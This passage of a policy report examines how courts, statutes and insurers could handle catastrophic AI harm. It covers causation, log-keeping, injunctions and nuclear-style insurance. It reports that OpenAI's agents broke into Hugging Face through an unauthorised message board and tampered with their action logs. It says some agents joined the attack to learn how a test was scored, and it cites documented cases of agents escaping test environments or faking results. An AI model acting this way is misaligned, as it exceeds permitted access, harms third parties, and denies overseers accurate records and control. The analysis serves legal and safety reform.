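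Parliament has retreated from a reversed burden of proof before. The original law on senior bank managers presumed them responsible for failures in their areas unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps. In 2016, Parliament replaced this presumption with a rule that requires the regulator to prove its case, even though the managers faced only fines and bans.

### Juries and technical foresight

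A jury applying clause 8 would have to decide what a reasonable person with a leading AI scientist's knowledge would have done. Experts disagree about how dangerous these systems are, so the defence could always find a respected scientist who would have gone ahead, and that alone might create a reasonable doubt.

Criminal prosecution can fail to reach senior executives. None stood trial over the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former technical pilot named Mark Forkner, with deceiving regulators about the plane's flight-control software. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

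The draft makes the jury's task easier by telling jurors to consider whether the defendant ignored warnings or test results, and whether he took precautions beyond the required ones. Jurors don't need to understand how the model works to judge whether someone read a report and did nothing about it. The easiest cases to judge would include that of an executive who continued a training run after an official had ordered him to stop.

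### Concealment

Those cases depend on someone having written a report. Personal liability for damages already gives executives a reason to avoid written warnings, and a possible life sentence gives them a stronger one. Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who falsifies or destroys required information faces up to two years in prison. That would hardly deter an executive who has already risked a life sentence, though prosecutors could also charge him with perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life.

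Heavier penalties for concealment would help only if someone discovered the concealment. The most important witnesses are therefore the engineers and researchers who see the test results, but clause 22 also makes them potential defendants. A prosecutor who wants their evidence against the chief executive needs to be able to promise them immunity from the start.

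## Proving harm in court and stopping a project before harm

Victims who sue for damages need much of the same evidence as a prosecutor, although they only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Even under strict liability, they have to connect a particular model to their loss, usually with records that its developer controls. Stopping a project before it causes harm requires different evidence, because a judge has to predict what the system would do.

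### What a claimant must still prove

Suppose AI agents control the chemicals at a city's waterworks. One night the water receives the wrong dose, and over the next week 800 people have stomach illnesses, compared with 200 in a normal week. The victims would have to prove:

- which model acted, since the waterworks uses agents from two developers;
- that the model caused the wrong dose, rather than a broken pump or an employee, and that the dose made people ill;
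- that the illnesses would not have happened anyway;
- how much each victim lost.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but must still prove that they suffered a loss and that the developer's AI caused it. Without these requirements, people could collect from AI companies that had nothing to do with their losses.

Strict liability makes causation simpler to prove. In a negligence case, a victim has to prove that a missing precaution would have prevented her illness, which is difficult when nobody fully understands the model. Under strict liability, she only has to prove that the model caused it.

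Statistics can be used to estimate how likely it is that she would have been ill anyway. The 600 extra cases are three-quarters of the 800, so each patient can show a 75% chance that the water caused their illness. All 800 could win, including the 200 who would have been ill regardless. If only 300 people had fallen ill, the water would have caused 100 of the cases, a third of the total, and no patient could show that it was the more likely cause of their illness. For this reason, some American courts want evidence that a drug or chemical at least doubled the risk of a disease.

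The same arithmetic could protect a developer from liability when its model gives many criminals a little help. If a terrorist had a 10% chance of making a virus without the model and a 15% chance with it, the model accounts for a third of that 15%. A statute could make the developer pay a third of the damages in such cases, instead of all or nothing.

The ARCH Act's threshold of 500 people injured or ill makes these estimates more important. If experts disagree about whether a normal week brings 150 cases or 350, their estimates of the illnesses caused by the model could range from 450 to 650, and the developer could owe nothing or the full amount under the act.

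Courts have sometimes helped claimants who could not tell which defendant had harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a man in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not fired the shot that hit the man. A court could do the same to the two developers at the waterworks, but it might hesitate because both hunters had been careless, while at least one developer had done nothing wrong.

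The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues for strict liability on the grounds that "victims can't prove what they can't see." This applies equally to causation, since a victim can't see which model changed the dose, just as she can't see how its developer tested it. Yet the institute's ARCH Act contains no duty to keep logs, no special right to disclosure and no presumption about causation.

### Rules that make proof easier

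American courts can order a company to hand over evidence, but usually only after the claimant has described a plausible case. A victim who cannot name the model that caused the damage may never reach that stage. A statute could help by letting victims ask at the outset which models had access to the damaged system.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives claimants more help. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, subject to protection for trade secrets. She must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the court will presume some of these in certain situations.

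| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use and caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
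| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the first, if a developer withholds the logs that show which model acted, the court presumes a defect but not a causal link. The claimant then has to rely on the rule about technical complexity to establish causation. An AI liability statute should close this gap by letting courts presume causation too.

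The directive would do little to prevent the development of AGI itself, because it requires a defect, lets only individuals claim compensation, and doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for internal research.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that the developer was at fault, and it was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that it had. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* notes. It would not have helped in a strict liability case, because the presumption depended on fault.

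The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal panel, has examined who is liable under English law for harm done by AI. According to Pinsent Masons, it concluded that businesses and individuals can be liable for harm they did not intend, and that strict liability might apply in some cases, such as under product liability rules. But the panel only explains existing law and can't create presumptions, so claimants still have to prove causation in the ordinary way.

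Clause 8 of ControlAI's draft British superintelligence bill contains presumptions about risk and recklessness. It presumes a substantial risk when a developer materially improves a dangerous skill such as hacking. It also presumes recklessness, unless there is evidence to the contrary, when a developer ignores the prescribed precautions and that failure is materially connected with the risk. These presumptions help prosecutors, who don't have to show that anyone suffered harm.

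The bill gives victims no right to damages, and clause 37 could obstruct their claims under other laws. The clause lets officials use the information they collect only for their work under the act and for investigating or prosecuting offences. If inspectors found logs showing which model had contaminated the water, victims apparently couldn't use the inspectors' copies and would have to get the logs from the developer. The clause needs an exception for civil claims.

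### Keeping and destroying logs

A useful log records which version of a model was running, what instructions it received, which tools it used and what it did. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. But the ARCH Act gives victims six years to sue from when they discovered their injury or should have discovered it, so a developer could lawfully delete the evidence long before anyone sued.

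The Institute for Law & AI recommends duties to monitor, report and respond to harm after deployment. A statute aimed at AGI should extend these duties to unreleased models, because a company may use its most capable system internally for months.

Another approach is to reward disclosure. The RISE Act, proposed in the US Senate, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models. VentureBeat points out that a company could instead accept liability and keep its specifications secret. Companies with the most to hide would be most likely to do this.

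American courts can also punish a party for losing evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. If records are lost because it didn't, and they can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. But the judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the records before telling the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company.

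This rule assumes that people destroy evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the logs of their actions, and nothing suggests that anyone at the company wanted them to. A court might therefore find no intent and withhold the severest penalties, even though the developer's system had damaged the evidence. A statute could instead require developers to store logs where their agents cannot change them. If a developer failed to do this and its model had access to the system where the harm occurred, the statute could let courts presume that the model caused the harm.

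### The Hugging Face breach as a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private test data to a public page.

OpenAI published its own findings and invited an outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning.

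This evidence is unusually good, but nobody had it at first. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to it until 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face already had. If OpenAI had not investigated or had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue.

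The table shows how far the published evidence would take a court.

| Issue | What the reports establish | Who holds the main records | What a court would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model acted | Mainly the research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Very little, since OpenAI built both |
| Causation | The agents reached dozens of servers and obtained limited private data | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Confirmation that the surviving logs are complete and accurate |
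| Whether it would have happened anyway | No human directed the agents to attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Evidence about any other intruders, if OpenAI blamed them for part of the loss |
| Amount | No audited figure | Hugging Face | The cost of repairs, staff time and lost business |
| Fault, if the claim requires it | OpenAI staff saw some of the unauthorized activity in late May | OpenAI | The agents' exact instructions, and internal messages showing who knew what |

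Strict liability would therefore have saved a claimant a great deal of work, because the most contested evidence concerns fault. The outside investigation did little to settle that evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and that, except where noted, the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But it also makes clear that OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 7 to 13 July, and the warning signs that matter most for fault came earlier. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, which a court could order the company to produce.

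OpenAI's staff saw agents using the message board and the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not realise how significant this was. The company could argue that no single person understood the danger. Some American courts have answered this kind of argument by adding together what different employees knew. Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether anyone at the company understood the danger.

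Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology claims in a lawsuit that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The group relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. The law does not prove what OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

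Hugging Face's chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. That is the only public figure for what the breach might be worth.

The ARCH Act would almost certainly not have applied. None of the reports describes deaths or injuries. Even if $100 million were an accurate measure of property damage, it would be a tenth of the act's threshold. The act also has a test for disruption of infrastructure or other vital systems. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but the published accounts describe stolen data and compromised servers, not a shutdown that crippled a state's economy.

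OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Even if its agents had broken into ten companies and caused each the same loss as Hugging Face, the total would not have exceeded the ARCH Act's $1 billion threshold. The EU directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, because only individuals can claim under it.

### Expert evidence about models

A jury can follow a log that shows an agent changing a chlorine dose, but it will need an expert to explain why the agent did so, or whether it would have done so with different instructions. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that the expert probably relied on enough data and applied reliable methods reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often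 it gives wrong answers.

Rerunning the model is one method that could meet this standard. Suppose an expert restarts the waterworks agent 200 times from its recorded state, and it adds the wrong dose 60 times. If she removes one ambiguous instruction and repeats the runs, and it then adds the wrong dose only twice, that is good evidence that the instruction contributed. Another expert can repeat the test, and the 200 runs show how much the results vary. But the method requires the original model, its instructions and a copy of the software around it. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights after the breach, so such tests may be possible if the company also kept the instructions and software.

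The agents' written reasoning is a less reliable guide to why they acted. METR's researchers used it to work out why the agents had joined the attack, and found that the most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring system worked. A developer's lawyer would ask how often this method gives the wrong answer. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced it. The transcripts are better evidence of what the agents knew and planned, and some agents recognised that their actions might be unauthorised.

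Estimates of catastrophic risk would be the hardest expert evidence to get admitted. An expert who puts the chance of disaster at 10% on the basis of experience cannot give an error rate for that estimate. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that judges may reject an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's own word. Excluding such an estimate could defeat a request to stop a training run, but it would seldom matter in a claim for damages, because the harm would already have happened.

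### Why companies may avoid writing things down

Executives who fear personal liability have a reason to avoid written warnings. Strict liability gives the company a similar reason to record less of what its agents do, because logs can connect its model to the harm.

*Catastrophic Liability* cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in the Japanese nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Companies followed the formal procedures while critical safety problems persisted. AI developers could similarly test only for the dangers on an official list.

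Aguirre expects strict liability to encourage good record-keeping, because developers would need the records to qualify for an exemption. This is plausible for a company with a narrow or passive system, but a company building AGI with no prospect of an exemption would have little reason to keep records that help its opponents.

Courts can partly correct this. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 ruling that a tugboat owner was careless not to carry a working radio, even though few owners did. Likewise, a developer that kept no logs could not excuse itself in a negligence case merely by showing that its competitors kept none. Under strict liability, where carelessness is irrelevant, a claimant would need the presumption of causation instead.

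American law already protects some kinds of honesty about accidents. If a company improves its safeguards after an accident, claimants usually can't use the improvement to prove it was careless. In aviation, courts in damages cases may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash, but they can use the facts its investigators collect. A similar body for AI could encourage engineers to speak openly and still give victims the evidence they need about which model did what.

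### Asking a judge to stop a project

Damages come too late if the harm is a catastrophe, so Aguirre also wants injunctions. He would allow them against activities that are clearly dangerous and "arguably pose a public risk", whereas existing American law requires much more than an arguable risk.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction (an order that applies until the case is decided) must show four things:

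- They are likely to win the case.
- They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships favours them.
- The order is in the public interest.

A mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. The Court sided with the Navy, largely because realistic training is important to national defence. AI developers would no doubt make a similar argument.

Human extinction would be irreparable, but it is hard to show that it is likely. Experts disagree greatly about the probability, and most who take the danger seriously would not say that a particular training run will probably cause a disaster.

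In a 1986 case, Judge Richard Posner proposed a different test, which weighs the cost of wrongly refusing an order against the cost of wrongly granting one, each multiplied by the probability of that error. Suppose that stopping a safe project would cost $20 billion, while allowing a dangerous one would cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. A judge using Posner's test should then stop the project if the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 0.2%. A judge who required catastrophe to be more likely than not would need a chance above 50%. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% for AGI as a whole falls between these thresholds, so the choice of test could decide the case.

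The older law of nuisance also sometimes lets courts prohibit an activity before it harms the neighbours. Lawyers call this anticipatory nuisance, and courts usually require the harm to be highly probable or nearly certain. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site and remove the waste, although experts disagreed about whether the chemicals would leak or explode. The court thought serious harm was highly probable, even if it might take years. One judge added that the more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability a court should require. Campaigners against AGI would cite this argument, but the judge was not writing for the court.

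Two men sued in an American court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In 2010, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, partly because a speculative fear of future harm did not give them the right to sue. A private citizen who sued to stop an AI project could face the same objection, even though the evidence of danger from AI is much stronger.

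Federal courts also normally require a private claimant to provide security for the losses an injunction would cause if it turned out to be wrong. Few campaign groups could cover the losses from delaying a project worth billions.

The two suits against OpenAI try to avoid these problems in different ways. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, describes the nonprofit's request for an order against further hacking. Such an order is easier to justify than a ban on training because the harm has already happened once. But the group was not a victim of the breach, and California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it diverted resources to respond to the wrongdoing.

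If a court had ordered OpenAI not to hack and its agents broke into another company's systems, a judge could hold OpenAI in contempt and fine it without waiting for a victim to sue. The order would not prohibit any model, but a developer that could not control its agents might have to stop running them.

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary order, before the trial, to halt new models that lack outside approval. He argues that Florida's consumer protection law expressly authorizes such orders, so the state need only show a substantial likelihood of winning and does not have to prove irreparable harm separately, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). If the court agrees, the state will not have to prove how likely a catastrophe is. But it would still have to explain why the remedy for misleading consumers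 about ChatGPT is to stop training its successors.

Florida also quotes Altman's warnings about AI. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by citing its decision to pause training of its most capable models. A voluntary pause makes an emergency order seem less urgent, but the company can end it whenever it chooses. The judge had not ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

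The ARCH Act lets the attorney general seek an injunction but doesn't specify when a judge should grant one. Because the Act's liability rule applies only after catastrophic harm has occurred, a developer could argue that a court has nothing to stop before that point. The drafters should state that the attorney general can seek an injunction before any harm occurs.

They should also replace the prediction with a condition a judge can check, such as whether a developer is training a covered system without an approved safety case. The statute would need to say explicitly that the state doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the ordinary test to a labour agency's request for an injunction because Congress had not clearly told courts to use a different one.

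### Orders from a minister

ControlAI's bill lets the Home Secretary, rather than a court, order a company to stop before harm happens. Clause 26 creates suspension notices for companies that may be breaking the law, and clause 29 creates emergency directions, which can apply even to a company that has broken no rule.

| | US preliminary injunction | UK suspension notice | UK emergency direction |
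|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge | The Home Secretary | The Home Secretary |
| Main test | Likely success in the case and likely irreparable harm | Reasonable belief that the company has broken or is likely to break the law, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | Reasonable belief that a dangerous skill has reached or is approaching a level that threatens national security, and that an order is necessary |
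| Duration | Normally until the case ends | Whatever period the notice specifies | Up to six months, renewable |
| Duty to consider the effect on the company | Yes | None stated | Yes, including whether milder measures would work |

Either British order would be much faster than a lawsuit and would not require proof that a catastrophe was likely. Anyone who disobeyed without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years.

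To renew an emergency direction, the minister must review it and explain the reasons to Parliament, but a suspension notice has no maximum duration and requires no such review. A minister who suspected even a minor breach could therefore use a suspension notice to avoid the stricter rules. The draft also provides no appeal. A company could seek judicial review, but the judge would mainly examine whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally, not whether the risk was real.

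Britain's workplace safety law allows both fast action and a proper appeal. An inspector can immediately stop work that risks serious injury. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but must normally stop work in the meantime. A legislature could give AI companies the same right of appeal, with a short deadline for the tribunal's decision.

A minister's power is also useless if the minister doesn't know about the danger or doesn't want to act. OpenAI didn't discover what its agents had done at Hugging Face until 20 July, after the attack was over. The British draft requires suppliers of computing power to report suspected offences, but it does not directly require developers to report an escaped agent. A government that wanted its country to build AGI first could decline to issue any notices. Letting victims or independent bodies apply to a court as well would reduce that risk.

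### Research that would help

Logging rules would help most in the short term, because no standard of causation can work if nobody knows which model acted. Engineers need to work out which records are enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, how to keep them out of the agent's reach, and how long companies can afford to store them. Researchers could test a proposed log on the Hugging Face breach by checking whether it would have identified OpenAI's agents on the first day.

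Courts also need accepted methods for showing why a model acted as it did. Researchers could take incidents whose cause they already know, give different experts only the logs and the model, and measure how often the experts identify the right cause. These tests would supply the error rates judges ask for, but they would require more access than outside investigators usually get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

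Estimating the risk of catastrophe is harder, but estimates could start from smaller incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Researchers can't infer much about risk from that number unless they also know how many times the agents ran without trouble. If developers had to report both figures, a judge could at least see whether escapes were becoming more common and how often an agent that got past one safeguard also got past the next.

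## Finding insurance for catastrophic AI harm

An insurer needs to estimate how often AI systems cause serious harm and how bad the harm could be, which is much the same information a judge needs when deciding whether to stop a project. If insurers can make these estimates, developers can buy cover, and victims can collect even when the developer runs out of money. Without such estimates, a law that makes insurance compulsory will stop developers from starting. A duty to insure could therefore make AI development safer or prevent it, depending on how much cover the law requires and how much insurers will sell.

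### What an insurer needs

Insurers often judge a new risk by criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2026), a think tank for the insurance industry, applied them to generative AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced them to six and tested particular AI dangers against those. The most important criteria for a catastrophe are loss data, independent losses, a limit on the largest loss, and control of moral hazard (the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay).

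**Loss data.** No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so insurers can't set premiums from past losses as they do for cars. The Geneva Association expects ordinary AI losses to become frequent enough to price in the medium term, but insurers can learn little about a rare, enormous loss from many small ones. They can instead model how a disaster would happen, as they do for hurricanes and terrorism. Trout finds that insurers can generally price dangers they have identified, even without knowing the odds, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. AI also changes quickly, so an insurer may assess one model and find a few months later that its customer is running a more capable one.

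**Independent losses.** Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than $200 million in a year is less than one in 500. But if all the companies use the same AI model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* that the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one provider's error.

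Insuring the developers is harder still, because there are too few of them to spread the risk. An insurer could balance their policies against unrelated business, such as house fires, but an AI catastrophe might also lead to claims on the insurer's life, property and cyber policies and reduce the value of its investments.

An insurer can cap its loss in the policy. The cap makes the policy possible to sell but leaves the developer or its victims with the rest of the loss. Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and employs Trout, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example is 500 times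 the commercial maximum.

Insurers control moral hazard by making customers pay part of each loss, charging riskier customers more and inspecting what customers do. All three are difficult when the developer knows far more about its model than the insurer does. The riskiest customers may also be the most eager to buy insurance. The Geneva Association found more interest in AI insurance among companies that had already had serious incidents.

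Leung and colleagues judge that hallucination (an AI system's false statements) meets all six criteria, but that the failure of a foundation model shared by many companies does not meet three of them, because the losses are not independent, have no clear maximum and would make premiums unaffordable.

### The market in late 2026

Most policies that cover AI losses do so without mentioning AI. Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this "silent" category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Insurers had a similar problem after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when they faced claims under policies written without hacking in mind. Lloyd's of London later required property insurers to state whether they covered hacking.

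Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their cover. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. A narrower form keeps cover for physical harm. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including for AI agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

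Insurers do not always use the exclusions they file with regulators. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026, but describes their rollout so far as limited. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to buy insurance elsewhere.

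The new exclusions matter less for a catastrophe than they seem to. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly already exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payout for any single error, however many people sue over it.

Specialist AI policies have low limits. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, and Leung and colleagues list limits of $50 million at AIUC and $25 million at Armilla, another specialist. Some policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could leave a frontier developer without cover, because nobody can fully explain how its models work.

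OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*, which relays a Financial Times report. The ARCH Act would begin to apply at $1 billion in property damage, more than three times that amount. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, and Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

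In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, but insurers agree with this one. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

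### The Price-Anderson Act

The nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s. Companies told Congress they would have to leave the field unless it limited their liability, and Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act now runs until the end of 2065 and covers reactor accidents in layers.

- **The operator's own policy.** The operator of a large reactor must buy the most liability insurance that private insurers offer, which since January 2024 has been $500 million per site.
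- **The industry pool.** If claims exceed $500 million, the operators of all large reactors contribute, wherever the accident happened. Each can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% if claims and legal costs require it, but no more than about $25 million per reactor in a year.
- **The cap.** With about 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Nobody owes more than that. Congress has promised to take whatever further action it thinks necessary to compensate victims, but has not committed a sum.

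The act also channels claims to the operator's cover. That cover protects anyone who might be liable, including the company that designed the reactor, so victims can collect without working out which company to blame. After a serious release of radiation, operators' liability is nearly strict because they must give up most of their defences, including the argument that they were careful.

A nuclear company that causes an accident pays no more per reactor into the pool than operators that had no part in it. The accident is expensive for that company because of its other losses, chiefly the wrecked plant. An AI developer might not lose its computers or models in a disaster, so a copy of the pool would leave it with less reason to be careful than a nuclear operator has.

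American insurers have not had to pay for a nuclear catastrophe. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the industry pool has never had to contribute. Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion, and the American liability cap would cover only a fraction of that.

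Congress wanted companies to build reactors, and the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents helped. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned nuclear plants argued that the cap was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld it, but accepted that Duke would probably not have been able to finish and run the plants without the act. The nuclear precedent is therefore a risky model for campaigners who want to prevent AGI. Strict liability and compulsory insurance would help them, but a cap would make AGI easier to develop.

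Removing the liability cap might not be enough, though. Japan's nuclear operators have had unlimited liability since 1961, yet the country went on to build more than 50 reactors. The law required only limited insurance, and operators could reasonably expect the state to help after a disaster, as it did after Fukushima.

### Trout's case for following the nuclear precedent

In his 2024 paper, Trout recommends applying the nuclear model to AI. Developers of frontier models would have strict, limited and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might identify these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as biological weapons) or what was harmed.

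Liability would be *strict* because developers can usually prevent such harm at the lowest cost, and because they impose far more risk on other people than those people impose on them. It would be *limited* because Trout thinks insurance premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. He replies to the objection that a cap encourages carelessness by pointing out that companies' assets already limit what they can lose. If the law sets the cap well above those assets and makes companies insure up to it, victims can collect more than they could without a cap.

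*Exclusive* liability means victims can claim only from the developer. This reduces litigation and stops one disaster from producing claims on the policies of a dozen companies, so insurers can offer more cover. But it also removes the pressure on suppliers, who were the ones that withdrew in the case of medical implants.

Trout would make insurance compulsory partly because even an overconfident developer can't ignore the premium. Requiring every developer to buy insurance also means insurers don't have to worry that only the riskiest ones will.

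He expects nuclear-style insurers to monitor safety as well as pay claims. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the operators' liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants and shares lessons between them. When one utility's managers ignored warnings, the institute passed the warnings to the utility's board and regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI institute with this power could help control reckless leaders. But the nuclear institute exists to keep reactors running safely, and its members would hardly have funded an institute that wanted to close their reactors.

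### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurance can also make customers more careless, so in a 2025 article Trout asks when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. He argues that they can help most where companies already take too little care, and he gives reasons to think that frontier AI developers do. They are racing each other, and their founders are overconfident. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can copy the results. A disaster at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the damage.

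Whether insurers would actually correct these problems depends on further conditions. The table applies the main ones to frontier AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The customers are large companies, which insurers can afford to monitor closely | Met |
| Policies are large enough that insurers must study the risk beforehand instead of waiting for claims | Not met: known limits are in the millions |
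| Liability is clear and strict | Not met in most cases |
| The law changes slowly and predictably | Not met |
| Harm appears soon after its cause | Partly met: a hacking agent does damage at once, but someone could misuse published weights years later |
| Insurers can identify what might go wrong | Partly met |
| A single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, covers the industry | Not met: several small insurers compete |
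| Developers have to buy catastrophe cover | Not met |

An insurer can reduce its costs by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid blame for them. Trout cites research on cyber insurance that found insurers hiring lawyers who buried damaging information after a breach. Strict liability makes hiding evidence of carelessness less worthwhile, because a customer is liable even if it was careful.

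A single insurer covering the whole industry has more reason to fund safety research, because it keeps the savings from every accident the research prevents. An insurer with competitors pays the full cost of its research but shares the benefit with them, and competition may also push it to set premiums too low.

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but probably won't without legislation. He favours requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks and only from a few major developers. He would also forbid these developers to rely solely on captive insurers, which they own themselves, because no outsider would then assess the risk. His employer could benefit from such a law, although he says it did not fund the research.

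His preferred insurer, a mutual owned by the frontier AI developers, presents a problem for anyone who wants to stop AGI. The developers would all want to prevent one another's accidents, but they would also want to keep building, and a mutual that refused to insure AGI would have to deny coverage to its own members.

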